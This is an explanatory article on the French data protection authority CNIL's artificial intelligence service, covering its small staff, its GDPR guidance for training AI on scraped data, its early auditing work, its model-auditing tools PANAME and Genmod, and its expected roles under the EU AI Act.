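The CNIL mostly organises its staff by sector, with separate teams for areas such as health and government affairs. In his 2023 interview with Polytechnique Insights, Vallet explained that AI was now appearing in all of these sectors. Tax officials were using it to find swimming pools in satellite images, hospitals to help with diagnoses, and schools to adapt lessons to each pupil. The sector teams would keep facing the same technical questions, so it made sense to have one group that could help them all.

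The coming European law was another reason. In August 2022 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, recommended giving the CNIL more resources and making it a national supervisor of AI. The CNIL cited that advice when it announced the service five months later, with four missions:

- improve the understanding of AI systems among CNIL staff, professionals and the public
- strengthen the CNIL's expertise in finding and preventing privacy risks
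- prepare for the AI Act
- develop relations with researchers and companies

The service belongs to the directorate for technology, innovation and artificial intelligence, alongside a technology expertise service, a small economic analysis team and LINC. It writes recommendations with the directorate in charge of legal advice, and helps other departments investigate complaints. If a job applicant complained that a program had unfairly rejected her CV, for instance, the complaints staff could ask Vallet's engineers how the program ranked candidates.

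This is why the team includes both lawyers and engineers. A lawyer can establish that a company must erase someone's data, but an engineer has to work out whether the company can remove that data from a trained model.

### Five people, then six

The CNIL planned for an AI service of five staff in January 2023. In October 2024 Vallet said it still had five, with skills in law, machine learning and cognitive science. The latest official figure is six, from the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026). Marie-Laure Denis, the CNIL's president, writes in the report that the service will need to grow. But the CNIL received no new posts for 2026.

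Vallet told Paris councillors in 2024 that low pay would push members of his team to leave, and that he would be happy if they stayed at least two years. If each member stayed exactly two years, a team of six would have to replace three people a year on average.

The small number slightly understates the effort, because other departments share the work. For example, the head of the economic affairs service explained in the CNIL's annual report how the regulator had written its AI recommendations.

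### How the guidance sheets came about

The guidance began with questions from organisations that wanted to build databases for training AI and did not know what was legal. At the Paris hearing, Vallet described how his team turned such questions into guidance sheets. The team first met people in the field, who often asked what they could do with data somebody else had collected. It then based a first draft on the answers and existing good practice.

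The CNIL then put the draft out for public consultation, summarised the responses and revised the text, and its college adopted the final version. Some sheets went through the process again after changes. By September 2024 the college had adopted a first group of sheets, and Vallet was waiting for professionals' comments on a second.

Researchers, associations and trade unions also took part in the consultations, but Vallet spoke mainly of feedback from "the sector" and from professionals, understandably, since they are the ones who have to apply the sheets. People whose data end up in a training set are less likely to read a draft recommendation and presumably relied on associations to represent them.

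The CNIL completed the set in 2025, with 13 sheets and a checklist. They cover every stage of developing an AI system, starting with which legal rules apply. The English versions on the CNIL's *Artificial intelligence* page are dated 5 January 2026.

The sheets cover the use of finished systems in much less detail, because the CNIL chose to start with development. It has addressed some uses in shorter question-and-answer pages, including two for schools. Vallet summarised another, on generative AI, for French universities in 2024. Its advice is to start from a specific need, prefer a system that runs on your own machines to a consumer service, and not give it personal data or let it make decisions.

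Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda* lists AI models among the subjects of the CNIL's guidance for 2026. AI agents carry out tasks with growing independence, and CIANum's *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a joint note by the CNIL and France's advisory council on AI and digital technology, warns that they weaken users' control over where their personal data go.

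### An example: a chatbot trained on forum posts

Vallet's 2024 slides list the questions that scraping the web for AI training data raises under the GDPR: whether the collection is lawful and on what legal basis, how to inform people, and how they can exercise their rights. These questions would arise, for example, if a company copied two million posts from public forums to train a home-repair chatbot. Anyone can read the posts, but many would contain personal data, such as usernames, addresses or a remark about an illness.

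The company could hardly ask every author for consent, so it would probably rely on legitimate interest. The CNIL allows this legal basis if the interest is legitimate, the processing is necessary for it, and the effect on people's rights and interests is not disproportionate.

A repair chatbot should easily meet the first condition. The second is harder, because the company needs the forum's advice on leaking taps but should leave out the usernames and certainly the section on family problems, which it doesn't need. The third depends on what could go wrong. Repeating a post about a tap would do little harm, but repeating one that gave an address and said when the house would be empty could do a lot.

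The company must also inform people, although a public notice may be enough if contacting each author would take disproportionate effort. If an author asks what data the company has about her, the CNIL recommends giving her the personal data in the training set, with any annotations and metadata, as long as this does not infringe intellectual property or business secrets, according to *CNIL's Recommendations on AI and the GDPR*, an article on the site AI-Regulation. If the company cannot tell which posts are hers, it may say so, and she can supply more information, such as her old username.

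The finished model is the most difficult part. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, concluded that the GDPR often applies to models trained on personal data because the models can memorise that data. To show that its model falls outside the GDPR, a company will usually have to show that the model resists attempts to extract the data.

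Such attempts can have ordinary motives. A summary of questionnaire responses by the CNIL (2025) gives the example of an employer who uses a model to find out about a job applicant's criminal record. Someone could likewise ask the repair chatbot about a neighbour.

Scraping remains one of the service's main subjects. The IAPP lists Vallet's 2025 talk on it as "Digital Harvests: Sowing the Seeds of Compliant AI-driven Web Scraping". In June 2026 LINC published three articles on scraping and how website publishers can stop bots from collecting their data.

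### Complaints about the rules

Dutheillet de Lamothe, then the CNIL's secretary general, told the Paris councillors that companies kept saying they did not understand the rules or know whether their projects were legal. They also feared that someone would later declare a project illegal and their bank would cut off the money. He mentioned the broader charge that the United States has the technology giants while Europe has the GDPR, and called it a caricature.

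He replied to the companies that the CNIL would give them instructions quickly, before the European authorities had agreed on theirs. He accepted that those authorities or a court might later contradict the CNIL on some point. If that happened, he said, the CNIL would warn companies that had followed its advice, give them time to change, and not fine them for having followed it.

That promise is useful but limited. He acknowledged that the CNIL cannot legally issue binding rulings, as French tax officials can, so a court could still overrule its advice. The companies' complaints also come second-hand from an official who had his answer ready, and the companies would probably state them more sharply.

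The people whose data companies collect have a different reason to object. Under legitimate interest, a company can start collecting their data without asking them, and a right to object is of little use to people who do not know their data is being collected. Vallet said in 2023 that AI systems sometimes use huge amounts of data without people's knowledge.

The CNIL requires developers to inform people and make it easier for them to exercise their rights. It has also published instructions for opting out of training by the main chatbots. These help chatbot users who do not want their conversations reused, but do much less for someone who wrote an old forum post and has never used a chatbot.

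The GDPR, on which the sheets are based, may change. The European Commission has proposed simplifying digital law, and a report from the French Sénat objects that the proposals would reduce the protection the GDPR gives.

### Vallet's own statements

In the 2023 interview, Vallet named transparency, automation and security as the main issues. He argued that transparency matters because people need to know that a system is processing their data before they can use their rights.

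Vallet said that having a person make the final decision in an automated process may not be enough, because people tend to trust machines too much. For example, a tax official who has to confirm two hundred swimming pools found by software in one morning may approve them all with barely a look if the software is usually right. Vallet therefore wanted regulators to examine how operators check the results and what part they actually play in the decision.

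He returned to this in his 2024 slides, which list excessive trust without checking among the limits of generative AI. The slides also cite research by Lukas Berglund and colleagues, who found that language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn that "B is A". This finding is a good example for a general audience, because a person who knows the first fact would be unlikely to miss the second.

On security, he was concerned about both attacks on AI systems and criminals using them, for example to send phishing messages or spread disinformation. This goes further than his 2022 article for LINC, which dealt with protecting the systems.

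He also wanted checks both before and after an organisation puts a system into use, and said the CNIL would have to develop methods for them, such as checklists and self-assessment guides. He described the GDPR as technologically neutral, so the CNIL had to work out what the regulation's general principles meant for AI. Asked about the United States, he said American technology executives had begun to welcome regulation, but their idea of adequate regulation might differ from Europe's.

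Vallet generally said "we", and most of this is close to the CNIL's official position, with no obvious disagreement. In a later podcast, Transcend's *Felicien Vallet, Head of AI at CNIL*, he and the host Ron De Jesus discussed risks to individuals, model training, and the difficulty of data minimisation, the GDPR's requirement to use only the data necessary for a given purpose.

### What he told Paris about auditing

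Vallet and his colleagues presented auditing with less confidence than any other part of the CNIL's AI plan. Pénélope Komites, the deputy mayor who chaired the 2024 hearing, asked what they meant by it and was told it was still in its infancy. The Ville de Paris minutes attribute that reply to Komites herself, but a CNIL official, probably Dutheillet de Lamothe, must have given it, because the speaker then handed over to "the head of service". Vallet said the CNIL was just beginning its work on checks before deployment.

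He pointed out that people use "audit" for many different things. The CNIL already had inspectors who visited organisations to check that they complied with the GDPR. It was harder to know what inspectors should do when a system was too opaque for them to tell easily whether it worked properly.

The CNIL had gained some practice from the 2024 Paris Olympics. The interior ministry was looking for suppliers of augmented cameras, which use software to analyse what people on camera are doing. About ten companies discussed the design and operation of their systems with the CNIL, which assessed them against the GDPR and the special law for the Games. It asked what training data the companies had used and whether there was a risk of bias.

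Nothing in Vallet's account suggests that the CNIL tested the software on real footage, so these discussions were probably a fairly light form of audit. He told the councillors that the CNIL was developing technical tools, but that it was wrong to imagine it had a "super" algorithmic toolbox, because the work was much more complicated than that. Vallet declined to comment when Komites brought up the police prefect's public remarks about the camera trial.

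The CNIL can also act against cameras without testing any software. In May 2025 it found that Nice could not lawfully use an algorithm to spot illegally parked vehicles outside schools. The Conseil d'État upheld that finding in January 2026, because the law allowed cameras on public roads but not systematic automated analysis of their images.

### The tools that exist now

Vallet also mentioned joint work with a body recorded in the minutes as "APRN". This is almost certainly PEReN, the French state's centre of expertise on digital regulation, which joined the CNIL in an auditing project nine months later.

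The CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced that project in June 2025, with 18 months of work planned. Researchers have published many ways to extract personal data from models, but their code is often only experimental, and there is no standard way to run the tests. PANAME is meant to gather tests into one software library that companies can use at reasonable cost. One such test might give a model the start of a sentence from its training data and check whether the model completes the sentence with a real telephone number.

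PEReN is mainly responsible for writing the library. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, contributes its knowledge of attacks. IPoP, a publicly funded research project, provides scientific leadership, and the CNIL steers the work and supplies the legal framework. The 18 months end in December 2026. In May, the CNIL still described the library as yet to come.

The other tool, Genmod, is already online. Vallet's service developed it with LINC, following work that Berkouk and Charles (2025) described for the lab in *Open source AI project*. It covers open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and republish. If the company in the earlier example released its repair chatbot this way and someone turned it into a gardening chatbot, the new model might still contain a forum user's address. Genmod shows which models descend from the original, so the user would know which others to check.

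The tool can show only that two models are related, so someone would still have to test the gardening chatbot to find out whether it had kept the address. The tool also relies on public information from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, so it probably misses links that nobody declared there.

According to the CNIL's notice of 26 August, *AI* (2026), the new version has an English interface and can update its data every week. A search through all of a model's relatives takes about twenty seconds. The notice dates the first release to November 2025, while the annual report dates it to December.

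### The CNIL's role under the AI Act

The CNIL's position under the AI Act is only partly settled. Denis writes in the annual report that the government has given it four roles, subject to confirmation by Parliament:

1. It continues to regulate algorithms that use personal data, as it already does under the GDPR.
2. It checks that nobody uses the AI systems the Act bans.
3. It raises the alarm when high-risk systems threaten fundamental rights.
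4. It acts as market surveillance authority for many high-risk systems, including those used in biometrics, employment, migration and law enforcement.

The first role does not depend on the AI Act, and the CNIL has officially held the third since 2025. In May 2026 the overall plan was still before Parliament, which helps explain the conflicting press reports that month. Digital Watch went further than Denis, describing the CNIL as already designated to monitor banned uses.

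The fourth role would change the CNIL's work the most. A market surveillance authority supervises products, so the CNIL could order the maker of a CV-sorting program to correct it or withdraw it from sale.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *France eyes decentralized EU AI Act enforcement in draft national law* that the government published its plan late, in September 2025, amid political turmoil. *EU AI Act Implementation*, another article on AI-Regulation, counts 17 market surveillance authorities in the draft. The CNIL would cover 15 uses of AI, and most operators would deal with a regulator they already know.

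Vallet's 2024 slides said that EU rules for many high-risk AI systems would apply from August 2026, and mentioned ten technical standards that the CNIL was helping to draft. According to the Sénat, delays to the standards led the EU to negotiate a postponement. Clubic's *Loi sur l'IA* (2026) reports that the European Parliament voted in June to give companies more time.

At the Paris hearing, Vallet said he hoped things would be clearer in two years. The delay gives his six-person team more time to prepare, though the CNIL still has no new posts for the work.
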